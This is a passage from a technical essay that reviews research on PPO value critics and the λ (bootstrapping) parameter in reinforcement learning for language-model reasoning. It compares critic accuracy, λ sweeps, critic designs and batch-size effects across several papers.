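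The 27-point loss in *VAPO* is better evidence. The paper attributes the loss to the reward decaying as it propagates back through the response, which implies that λ_critic was below 1 in that run. It does not state the value, or whether the critic's λ also varied with response length. If the critic used a length-adaptive λ with VAPO's α of 0.05, the observed reward would have had an average weight of 5% in the critic's targets.

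Without critic pretraining, VAPO scored 49 points lower, and its responses collapsed as they did in plain PPO. Because that run still had λ_critic = 1, observed rewards would eventually have corrected the critic's low predictions on early prefixes. But the policy bootstrapped from those predictions from the first update and stopped reasoning before the critic improved.

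## How accurate critics are on unfinished responses

Training a critic on observed rewards gives it the right target on average, but does not establish how accurate its predictions are. No single measure of accuracy is enough, because a critic used for bootstrapping needs a different kind of accuracy from one used only as a baseline.

### Level and change

A critic's level is accurate if V(s_t) is close to the true expected reward at the prefix s_t. Its changes are accurate if V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) is close to the true change in expected reward, which is the advantage of token t.

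At λ = 1, the advantage at a prefix depends only on the level there. With rewards of zero and one, its average square is

V*(s_t)(1 − V*(s_t)) + e(s_t)²

The first term measures the randomness of the continuation. At even odds it is 0.25, and a level error of 0.1 adds only 0.01, so an error of that size does little harm in a baseline.

At low λ, the advantage consists mostly of predicted changes, and a good level does not guarantee those. Suppose the model solves half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that recognizes the prompt and ignores the response predicts 0.9 or 0.1 throughout. It reduces the variance of the advantages from 0.25 to 0.09, an explained variance of 0.64. But every TD error except the last is zero, so

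A_t = λ^(T−t) (R − V)

With this critic, lowering λ only shrinks the weights of early tokens and adds no information about individual tokens. By contrast, a critic with a constant error is a noisier baseline, but the changes in its value estimates are correct up to the last token.

Changes in expected reward from one token to the next are hard to predict partly because they are small. True advantages average to zero at every prefix, so these changes are uncorrelated, and their squares add up, on average, to the variance of the final reward. For a prompt with even odds of success and a response of 1,000 tokens, the typical change per token is √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.016. An error of 0.1 in the critic's estimate is about six times as large. Errors at neighboring prefixes are usually similar, so they partly cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other, but a critic can still estimate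 expected reward fairly well without getting the direction of most changes right.

### Sampling continuations from a prefix

Researchers can't observe the expected reward at a prefix, but they can estimate it:

1. The policy writes a response, and the researchers cut it at a chosen point.
2. The policy continues from that prefix n times, independently.
3. A checker scores the n completed responses, and their average reward is the estimate.
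4. The researchers compare this estimate with the critic's prediction.

Sampling several continuations from the same prefix is possible because feeding the prefix back into a language model restores the state exactly, which is rarely possible with a robot. The fraction of continuations that succeed is an unbiased estimate of p, the true chance of success, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n continuations. The number of continuations per prefix ranges from 16 in the main benchmark of *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) to 256 in *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025). When p is 0.5, the standard errors are 0.125 and 0.031, so even a perfect critic would show some error when compared with these estimates.

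Measuring a change takes more samples, because both estimates contribute noise. To measure a change of 0.016 with a standard error of the same size, a researcher would need about 2,000 continuations from each of the two prefixes. Studies therefore compare prefixes that are a reasoning step or a tenth of a response apart, and miss any rises and falls in between.

### Good difficulty estimates, poor rankings

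In 2024, when responses were still short, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with at most 1,024 tokens per response. They tried λ values from 0.95 to 1, and λ = 1 worked best. For the larger model on competition problems, they compared the critic's prediction at each reasoning step with the success rate of 256 continuations from that step.

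The share of predictions within 0.05 of the sampled rate started low and gradually rose to about 65%. The critic gave high predictions to some prefixes with almost no chance of success and low predictions to some good ones. Errors grew towards the end of a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization there, while later steps are more varied.

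In another test, they sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the best one its highest prediction. For most of training, it did so about as often as chance (one time in five). Near ties between steps cannot fully explain this, because averages of a few continuations picked the best step much more reliably.

Yet the critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks. They calculated it against sampled success rates rather than single rewards, so a perfect critic would score close to one. The critic looked well trained by that measure, but it still could not identify which next step was better.

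Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO replaces the critic with the average reward of nine continuations from each reasoning step. It passed PPO's best accuracy on the competition problems in about a ninth as many training steps for the smaller model and just over a third as many for the larger one. It also took less total time, although each step was slower. They attribute the improvement to the value estimates, which they describe as the only difference between the methods. But their PPO runs used λ = 1, while VinePPO's advantage is the difference between two successive estimates, as at λ = 0, so the methods also differ in how much the policy relies on those estimates. Full bootstrapping adds no bias here because fresh continuations give correct value estimates on average after every candidate step.

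Later critics have a similar weakness. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) froze a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained critics on its responses. They tested the critics on about 5,000 prefixes from 1,000 mathematics problems, with 20 continuations per prefix. The table shows the average absolute error.

| Prediction | Critic targets at λ = 0.95 | Critic targets at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
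| Critic, before training on these problems | 0.169 | 0.161 |
| Critic, after training on them | 0.158 | 0.152 |
| Mean reward of 40 responses to the prompt | 0.164 | 0.164 |

The critic's individual predictions were also close to the prompt's mean reward, with differences clustered around zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that PPO's critic degenerates into the group mean that GRPO uses. That is a little harsh on the level of the critic's predictions, because before training on these problems it matched a mean of 40 rewards it had not seen, and much of the remaining error may be noise. With 20 continuations, each with a 50% chance of success, even a perfect critic would have an average error of about 0.09 from noise alone. But if the critic predicts little beyond the prompt's difficulty, it is close to the flat critic described above, and a low λ mainly removes weight from early tokens.

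One of the two methods that Chen and colleagues propose gave a better estimate from the same responses, with an error of 0.136. It groups responses by the numbers that have appeared in them so far and averages the rewards in each group. On science questions, where numbers are rarer, it did no better than the prompt's mean reward.

Shan and colleagues tested whether larger critics are more accurate by training critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy. All sizes had similar errors, and the results varied sharply between random seeds. The researchers suggest that a critic which outputs a number in a single pass cannot do enough sequential computation to evaluate a partial solution. They instead propose a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10.

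They also tested whether each kind of critic could pick the best of several candidate segments, determining the best one from 32 continuations per candidate.

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Critic that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic did better than chance, which Kazemnejad's critic did not for most of its training, but it still chose the wrong one of two candidates 40% of the time. The reasoning critic's squared error was only 20% lower on problems like those in training, but its margin over chance was at least twice the ordinary critic's with either two or eight candidates. The difference in squared error therefore understated how much better the reasoning critic ranked candidates.

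Reinforcement learning at λ = 1 with the reasoning critic reached an average accuracy of 51.9% on six mathematics tests. Three runs with an ordinary pretrained critic averaged 50.9%, and three with GRPO averaged 50.0%. The improvement is small for a method that needs about twice as much computation per iteration as PPO, but λ = 1 makes the least use of a critic that ranks well.

A critic's predictions can also respond late to mistakes. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, with two examples, predictions that did not fall where an error occurred, and that rose when the model verified a conclusion but not at the earlier steps that led to it. The paper attributes this to training the critic to predict the final outcome rather than the correctness of the current step. That explanation is incomplete, because an error that ruins the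 answer lowers the chance of final success as soon as it occurs, and an accurate prediction of the outcome would fall at the same point. If the prediction falls late, either the critic missed the error or the policy could still have recovered from it.

The delay matters more at low λ. If the critic's prediction drops 100 tokens after the mistake, the token responsible receives 0.6% of that drop at λ = 0.95 and 90% at λ = 0.999.

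### The direction of predicted changes

In *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues tested directly whether the critic's prediction moves in the same direction as the success rate over the course of a response. At five points in the training of an eight-billion-parameter model, they sampled eight responses to each of 64 training problems and cut every response at nine places, from 10% to 90% of its length. They estimated the success rate at each cut by sampling 128 continuations, then compared how it and the critic's prediction changed between neighboring cuts. Across all checkpoints, they sampled 5.9 million continuations for ordinary PPO and their own method combined.

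For the ordinary PPO critic, they did so 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one response, the model correctly derived sin² x = 0 and then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The success rate fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

Chance agreement is 50% only if rises and falls are equally common, so the final figure may not be worse than guessing even though it is below 50%. If 60% of true changes are falls and the critic predicts rises 70% of the time, with no relation between the two, they agree in 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46% of cases. The measure also gives a change of 0.02 the same weight as one of 0.99. The figure is good evidence that the critic's changes carried little information about direction, but not that the critic systematically predicted the wrong direction.

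Wang and colleagues' own critic uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If rewards are zero or one, Bayes' rule gives the effect of a token on the true log-odds:

logit V*(s_{t+1}) − logit V*(s_t) = log [ P(a_t | s_t, R = 1) / P(a_t | s_t, R = 0) ]

The right-hand side compares how often the token occurs in successful and failed responses from the same prefix. In the earlier example with two candidates, the chance of success was 0.6. The policy chose the weaker token 40% of the time, and 30% of those responses succeeded. That token therefore occurs in 20% of successes and 70% of failures. After that token, the odds of success fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.43, a probability of 0.3.

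An ordinary critic outputs a separate prediction at every prefix. The log-odds critic outputs an increment at each prefix, adds it to all the earlier ones and converts the sum into a probability. Its training target is still the final reward, but it uses cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. Each increment affects every later prediction, so its gradient combines all their errors. The design changes which sequences of predictions are easy to learn, but it adds no information, because any sequence of predictions between zero and one can be written as such a sum.

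To compare the designs fairly, Wang and colleagues trained three critics on the same fixed policy.

| Critic | Direction correct, all nonzero sampled changes | Direction correct, changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.70% | 51.14% |
| Log-odds, cross-entropy | 52.71% | 53.94% |

The log-odds design added two percentage points, though the 95% confidence intervals of the two cross-entropy critics overlap slightly. Even the best critic got the direction wrong 47% of the time. The gap was wider when policy and critic trained together, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints, but in that setting each critic scored responses from its own policy.

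These small differences accompanied the gains in mathematics described earlier, which were 7.0 points over PPO for the smaller model and 8.4 for the larger one. The larger model still gained 7.5 points with one response per prompt instead of eight.

All of these runs used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic, so correcting the direction of the predicted changes could not have removed a bias. A better critic could help mainly by reducing noise, which depends on the level of its predictions. That level improved with the log-odds critic, whose predictions on AIME problems were closer to the sampled success rates at every position tested. The loss function also contributed, because an ordinary critic with cross-entropy did better than standard PPO, though not as well as the log-odds critic. The two extra points of direction accuracy are therefore better understood as a sign of a better-fitted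 critic than as the cause of an eight-point gain, and they do not show that the critic is accurate enough for a low λ.

The paper's measure of advantage signs needs more caution. Wang and colleagues calculated reference advantages by replacing the critic's prediction in R − V(s_t) with the sampled success rate. Over the last four checkpoints, their critic's advantages had the same sign as the reference 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's did. But when a prediction is strictly between zero and one, the outcome alone determines the sign of R − V(s_t), however poor the critic is. The reference is exactly zero when all 128 continuations end the same way as the response, and the measure then counts any nonzero advantage as a disagreement. Such prefixes seem to have been more common under PPO, where fewer neighboring cuts showed any change in the sampled success rate.

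| Training step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of cuts with some change, PPO | 67.5% | 58.7% | 53.4% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Pairs of cuts with some change, log-odds critic | 69.4% | 72.5% | 68.2% | 67.3% | 67.6% |
| Difference in points | 1.9 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| Gain in advantage sign accuracy, in points | 1.8 | 15.3 | 16.6 | 19.9 | 19.4 |

The last two rows are very similar, so the gain in sign accuracy probably comes mostly from this difference between the policies' responses rather than from better predictions.

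### Critics that see the answer

One remedy for a critic that struggles to judge partial solutions is to give it information that the policy does not have. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a privileged value function. In *Le Critique*, they trained a four-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task, with λ = 1 for both policy and critic. They compared the privileged critic with an ordinary critic trained in the same way and, where there were several responses per prompt, with the group mean.

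| Task | Extra input to the critic | Responses per prompt | Result with the privileged critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, a mixture of generated puzzles | Correct answer | 1 | Kept improving after the ordinary critic's run leveled off |
| Reasoning Gym | Correct answer | 8 | Small gain over the ordinary critic |
| CodeIO, predicting a program's input or output | The other three responses and their rewards | 4 | Beat both alternatives, by a margin that grew during training |
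| Sudoku, one cell per turn | Solved grid | 4 | Largest gain over the ordinary critic |

The privileged critic gave the highest average reward in all four settings, including CodeIO and Sudoku, where the ordinary critic got a lower reward than the group mean. The averages cover two runs each for Reasoning Gym and three for the other tasks. The two critics used equal computing resources, while the group-mean runs needed fewer machines.

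The policy does not receive the extra information directly. At λ = 1, the privileged critic is still only a baseline if its extra input is independent of the current token, given the prefix. Any gain must then come from a better baseline, which makes the update less noisy. In practice, as with clipping, the baseline's contribution to the expected update cancels only approximately, because the training code masks tokens whose probability has changed too much.

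A grading guide meets this condition, as a reference answer does, and so do the other responses in the group with their rewards. Information that depends on a_t does not, and giving the critic even one extra token is enough to stop learning. If a perfect critic receives a_t as input, it predicts the expected reward after a_t. Subtracting that prediction from the reward leaves an average advantage of zero for every candidate token, good or bad.

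Below λ = 1, the privileged critic's errors at later prefixes can bias the gradient like those of any other critic.

The extra inputs would add little for a perfect critic. A Sudoku puzzle determines its solution, and the other responses to a prompt are independent samples from a policy whose success rate a perfect critic would already predict correctly. But an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to tell whether a partly filled grid can still be completed, while a critic given the solution only has to compare the grid with it. This fits Shan and colleagues' view that critics are limited more by computation than by data.

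The privileged critic's explained variance, measured against the observed reward, was higher in every setting. Both this improvement and the gain in reward were smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight responses and largest on Sudoku. However, a critic can raise its explained variance just by inferring the prompt's difficulty from the other responses' rewards. Venkatraman and colleagues did not sample continuations from the prefixes, so it is unknown whether seeing the answer also helps a critic predict which step raises the chance of success.

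## Experiments that vary the policy's λ

Two 2025 studies that trained language models at different values of λ_policy reached opposite conclusions about bootstrapping from the critic. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, found λ = 1 more stable and more effective than 0.95, as one might expect given that critics often misjudge which step helps. In the VC-PPO experiments, however, Yuan and colleagues got their worst AIME results at λ_policy = 1.

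### Two opposite results

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and general reasoning problems, without fine-tuning them first. They used no KL penalty and gave a reward of one for a correct final answer. Their main runs used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. The largest model's responses grew to thousands of tokens, and it scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's GRPO run on the same base model scored 47.0% and took about ten times as many training steps.

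Their comparison of λ values was much shorter, running for 200 steps with responses of roughly 300 to 1,200 tokens. At λ = 1, the training reward rose quickly and settled near 0.8. At 0.95, it rose slowly and response length became unstable. λ = 1 also did better in another comparison, which started from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model. Hu and colleagues attribute the result to having enough responses per update that noise averages out and bias becomes the larger problem. Each of their updates used 8,192 responses, 64 for each of 128 prompts.

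Yuan and colleagues kept λ_critic at 1 and varied only λ_policy. The table gives accuracy in percent. Codeforces refers to a set of programming-contest problems.

| Test | λ_policy = 0.9 | λ_policy = 0.95 | λ_policy = 0.99 | λ_policy = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| AIME, solved at least once in 32 attempts | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | 48.1 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.9 |
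| Codeforces | 11.7 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

They recommend any λ of at least 0.95 but below 1. In a 4,000-token response, the observed reward supplies an average of 0.5% of the estimate at λ = 0.95, 2.5% at 0.99 and 100% at 1. The sweep tested no values between 0.99 and 1, so the best setting could lie anywhere in that gap.

Yuan and colleagues argue that a lower λ makes the policy learn faster when computing power is limited. They write the variance of an advantage as a sum of the variances and covariances of its TD errors, and a lower λ shrinks the weights of the later errors. With a perfect critic, the covariances would be zero. If every TD error in a 4,000-token response also had the same variance, lowering λ from 1 to 0.99 would cut the average variance of the advantages about 40-fold. The reduction would be smaller with a real critic, because its errors add variance as well as bias.

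### How the two setups differ

| | *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | VC-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| λ_critic | Probably the same as λ_policy | 1 |
| Critic at the start | Language model with a random output layer | Pretrained on observed rewards |
| Policy at the start | Base model | Base model fine-tuned on a few dozen reasoning examples |
| Responses per batch | 8,192 | Not stated |
| Policy updates per batch | 1 | One per mini-batch, number not stated |
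| Response length | About 300 to 1,200 tokens | Context limit of about 8,000 tokens |
| Measure | Reward on training problems | Accuracy on test problems |

The critic's targets are probably the most important difference. Hu and colleagues define the target as the advantage plus the critic's prediction, so a run at λ = 0.95 would normally train the critic on bootstrapped targets too. Their pseudocode covers only λ = 1, where the target is the final reward. Unless the code for the 0.95 run used a different definition, the comparison changed both λ_policy and λ_critic.

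The studies agree where their settings overlap. The plain PPO run in VC-PPO also used λ = 0.95 for both the policy and the critic, without pretraining the critic on the task, and it scored 5.6% on AIME as its responses collapsed. Hu and colleagues did not test the combination that worked for Yuan and colleagues, which was a low λ_policy with a pretrained critic and observed-reward targets.

With λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reached 48.1% on AIME, and the VC-PPO sweep reached 29.4%. These scores are hard to compare because *Open-Reasoner-Zero* trained a 32-billion-parameter model for about 1,200 steps, while the VC-PPO sweep used a shorter context to save time. In a longer-context run with λ_policy below one, VC-PPO reached 48.8% on AIME 2024, close to the *Open-Reasoner-Zero* score. The training data differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that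 λ = 1 may slow learning without lowering the accuracy the model eventually reaches.

The main runs in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* also provide evidence about the length collapse. Their critic began with a random output layer and learned alongside the policy, yet responses became longer. This partly supports the inference that an untrained critic does not by itself shorten responses at λ_policy = 1. However, this critic did not start as a reward model, so its early errors may have followed a different pattern.

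Hu and colleagues compared PPO at λ = 1 with GRPO on a seven-billion-parameter model. After about 240 steps, GRPO's reward became unstable and its responses degenerated into repetition that ran to the length limit, while PPO remained stable. They credit PPO's critic, which predicted lower rewards for repetitive text. Such a critic can help even when it serves only as a baseline, because a failed response then mainly penalizes the tokens that led into the loop and hardly penalizes the looping tokens.

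### Changing one component at a time

Qi and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (BPCO), on the small set of solvable problems they used to compare critic targets. They split each iteration's 1,024 responses into four policy updates of 256. The table's rows follow the order of their changes, and every row from the second onward uses the new clipping rule.

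| Setup | λ_policy | λ_critic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1 | 1 | Reward rose, then collapsed |
| New clipping rule | 1 | 1 | Stable |
| New clipping rule | 0.99 | 0.99 | Unstable |
| Critic's output limited to the reward range | 0.99 | 0.99 | Reward approached one |
| Observed rewards as critic targets | 0.99 | 1 | Faster and steadier |
| No advantage normalization | 0.99 | 1 | Similar reward, better AIME 2025 accuracy |

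The collapse in the first row shows that λ = 1 does not guarantee stable training. Under PPO's usual clipping, with a margin of 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.001 to 0.0012, or from 0.5 to 0.6, before the token stops contributing to the gradient. Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) replaces this rule with one that allows every sampled token the same absolute change in probability. Changing only the clipping rule stabilized training at λ = 1.

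That also helps explain why ordinary PPO did not collapse at the same λ in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. Hu and colleagues made only one policy update per batch, so clipping had no effect, since it cannot affect the first update. Qi and colleagues made four updates per batch, the last three using responses from a slightly older policy.

Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again even under DPPO. The critic's linear output layer had no limits and predicted values outside the range from zero to one, although an average of rewards in that range can't lie outside it. Qi and colleagues passed the output z through a function that cannot leave the range:

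V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

At λ = 0.99, unlike at λ = 1, an extreme prediction also biases the estimates of earlier tokens. Limiting the critic's output caps the error that any one prediction can pass on to the policy, though it doesn't make the critic accurate.

Qi and colleagues object to advantage normalization because it keeps updates large when there is little left to learn. If the policy solves 99% of its problems and the critic always predicts 0.99, the advantage at λ = 1 is +0.01 for a solved problem and −0.99 for a failed one. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so normalization makes the advantages about ten times as large. In the experiment, the normalized advantages grew as the policy approached a perfect score.

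This explanation is incomplete. Wei and colleagues point out that common optimizers such as AdamW already make updates largely independent of the gradient's overall size. Such an optimizer would offset much of a slow decline in the advantages, with or without normalization. But it would not stop normalization from giving a batch with almost no signal as much influence as an informative one. Because λ also changes the size of the advantages, experiments on λ that differ in normalization are not directly comparable.

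### An intermediate amount of bootstrapping

Qi and colleagues then compared three settings for the policy's λ, all with observed-reward targets for the critic. A fixed λ_policy of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell after an early peak. Setting λ_policy to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The length-adaptive rule with α = 0.4 learned faster than λ_policy = 1 and maintained AIME accuracy better than 0.99, so Qi and colleagues judged it the best compromise.

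For a 250-token response, this rule gives a λ of exactly 0.99. For 8,000 tokens it gives about 0.9997, and the observed reward supplies an average of 37% of the estimate, compared with a little over 1% at a fixed 0.99. On long responses, the rule therefore bootstraps much less than a fixed λ of 0.99 but more than λ = 1, and its results fell between the two. The experiment supports moderate bootstrapping, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting λ to each response, because a fixed λ of 0.9997 might have done equally well.

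The falling AIME accuracy at 0.99 does not show that bootstrapping harms generalization either. The policy wrote about 1,050 responses for each training problem over a full run, so it could easily have overfit. When Qi and colleagues gave the critic the reference answer, the policy also learned faster and its AIME accuracy peaked earlier. Anything that speeds up learning on such a small training set may make the decline start sooner.

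The larger experiments compared complete methods, all of which used DPPO. The standard critic method already had observed-reward targets and a length-adaptive λ, and BPCO added only the limited output range and unnormalized advantages. The group method was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. It drew 16 responses per prompt and the critic methods drew one, but the total number of responses was the same.

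| Model and task | BPCO against the standard critic method | BPCO against the group method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 40,300 mathematics problems | Better | Better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, mathematics | Better | About equal |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | Better; the standard method stopped improving on AIME 2025 within 100 steps | Better |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, open-ended prompts graded by a language model | Faster, with a slightly higher final reward | Faster at first, then about equal |

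On the 40,300 problems, responses could be up to 24,000 tokens long. Removing the output limit slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy, while restoring normalization made results only slightly worse. Showing the critic the reference answer now improved results on AIME as well as in training, presumably because overfitting was less of a risk.

None of these runs varied λ_policy, so they don't show how much bootstrapping is best at scale. But other choices can change the outcome greatly even under the same λ rule. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the output range and normalization made the difference between a run that stalled and one that beat the group method. Qi and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of responses, without counting the extra computation and memory that a critic needs.

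### Batch size, alignment and noise

Hu and colleagues' explanation is that large batches remove the reason to bootstrap. Varying the batch size can test this, and Wei and colleagues varied it in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models.

Their analysis uses the approximation c/√(1 + ν/B) for the cosine between a batch's gradient and the true one. The alignment c is the cosine between the true gradient and the estimator's average gradient μ. The noise scale ν is the variance of a single response's gradient divided by the squared length of μ. A batch gradient consists of μ plus noise whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/B, so its expected squared length is

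‖μ‖² (1 + ν/B)

Its expected component along the true gradient is c‖μ‖ for any batch size. The approximation divides that component by the square root of the expected squared length, and is accurate when the gradient's length varies little between batches.

For batches much smaller than ν, the cosine is about c√(B/ν), so the method with the larger c²/ν gives the better direction. For very large batches it approaches c, and only alignment counts. If PPO has lower alignment than GRPO but enough of a noise advantage to lead at small batches, GRPO overtakes it at

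B* = (c_PPO² ν_GRPO − c_GRPO² ν_PPO) / (c_GRPO² − c_PPO²)

As the two alignments approach each other, the denominator goes to zero and the crossover moves beyond any practical batch size. Heavily bootstrapped PPO should therefore lose to GRPO at some usable batch size, while lightly bootstrapped PPO should match it. The formula also applies to two PPO runs with different λ values, so it gives a prediction about the best λ too.

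Wei and colleagues tested it in three settings.

| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small neural network | Qwen2.5-3B base model | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens over 64 turns |
| Responses or episodes per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| α for PPO | 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 | Same as control tasks | 0.5 and 1.5 |
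| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Runs per configuration | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The reward came only at the end in every setting. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective, which drops a token from the update if its probability ratio is outside the range 0.5 to 5. The critics learned from observed rewards and received extra information, such as a reference solution or the tests that grade a terminal task. PPO sampled one response per prompt, while GRPO usually sampled 16.

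### What happened as batches grew

The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests. Averaged over a long response, the observed reward makes up 10% of the estimate at α = 0.1, 43% at α = 0.5 and 73% at α = 1.5.

| Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
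| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

The three PPO columns are the best direct evidence on how the best λ changes with batch size. With four responses per update, α = 0.1 (heavy bootstrapping) scored 0.9 points above α = 1.5 (light bootstrapping). The lead shrank to 0.4 and then 0.1 as the batch grew, and from 256 responses onward α = 0.1 trailed by 1.2 to 1.6 points. Its early lead is smaller than the standard error, so the runs don't show that heavy bootstrapping beats light at small batches. At 1,024 and 4,096 responses, its deficit is at least four times the standard error. α = 0.5 scored at or near the top at every batch size.

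Bootstrapping explained only part of PPO's lead over GRPO at small batch sizes. With four responses per update, even PPO with α = 1.5 scored 1.2 points higher than GRPO, which had only two responses per problem at that size. When both responses succeeded or both failed, the pair gave GRPO no learning signal.

Terminal agents showed a similar pattern, with larger gaps. The scores are average rewards on two test sets, in percent.

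| Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

Each cell comes from a single training run, so differences of one or two points between the PPO columns mean little. The clearer pattern is that both PPO columns lead GRPO at the smaller batch sizes but not at 2,048.

The control tasks were Pendulum, in which the policy swings a pole upright with one motor, and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six controls. Wei and colleagues counted a method as ahead if its lead exceeded two standard errors.

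| Task and episode length | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | GRPO ahead from 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Tied at 16,384 | PPO still ahead at 16,384 |
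| HalfCheetah, 200 | Tied from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |

GRPO generally took longer to catch up with PPO when episodes were longer, the task was harder, or PPO bootstrapped less. Wei and colleagues also ran PPO with λ = 1 on these tasks. On a scale from zero to one, its average score stayed within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. Once the observed reward supplies about three quarters of the estimate, removing the rest of the bootstrapping seems to change almost nothing. PPO's remaining lead in HalfCheetah therefore comes mainly from a good baseline. The language-model runs did not include λ = 1, so extending this conclusion to text is an extrapolation.

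In the control tasks, the gradient measurements fit the explanation. Wei and colleagues estimated c and ν from batches of 65,536 episodes and used them to predict the cosine at smaller batch sizes, with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. When episodes lengthened 40-fold, from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose 28-fold in HalfCheetah (from 144 to 4,032) and 41-fold in Pendulum (from 13 to 533). If text behaves the same way, longer responses need larger batches to make the noise of an unbiased estimate negligible.

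### The cost of a critic

Larger batches take more computation to generate, so a method that works with small ones can save computation even if it has to train a critic. In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 responses per update scored 33.8, about the same as GRPO's 32.9 with 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that PPO took 91 hours on H100 graphics processors and GRPO took 342. The PPO estimate excludes about 50 hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all of that time to this one run brings PPO to about 141 hours, still well under half of GRPO's total.

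At 2,048 responses per update, the advantage reversed, and GRPO matched both PPO versions with 18% to 29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 responses per update had the highest average of any run, including those with 4,096 responses. All these computation figures are estimates for an efficient implementation and exclude idle time and the processors that run the terminal environments.

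In mathematics, a more accurate critic made little difference to the trained policy. With α = 1.5, a critic given the reference solution explained 97% of the variance in rewards at the last token, against 53% for one given only the policy's input. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response. The policies trained with them differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems at every batch size tested. Lightly bootstrapped PPO may not need an accurate critic near the end of a response, because the observed reward has most of the weight there.

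The batch-size comparison has several limitations. Every run within a setting had the same number of updates, so runs with larger batches also trained on more responses. The learning rate did not change with batch size, although less noisy gradients might allow larger steps. Wei and colleagues measured alignment and noise only in the control tasks, where each update used fresh episodes and moved a fixed distance along the gradient. In the language-model runs, AdamW, token averaging and slightly outdated responses all weaken the link between the gradient's direction and training progress.

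### What batch size explains, and what it leaves open

The failures at low λ all stem from the critic. In Hu and colleagues' 0.95 run, plain PPO in VC-PPO and the first 0.99 run in BPCO, the policy bootstrapped from a critic that had no suitable pretraining. The critic also learned from its own predictions in the latter two runs, and very probably in Hu and colleagues' run. Low λ_policy values worked after Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic on observed rewards, and after Qi and colleagues limited its output. The *Open-Reasoner-Zero* result is therefore good evidence against lowering both λ values with an untrained critic, but much weaker evidence against lowering λ_policy alone.

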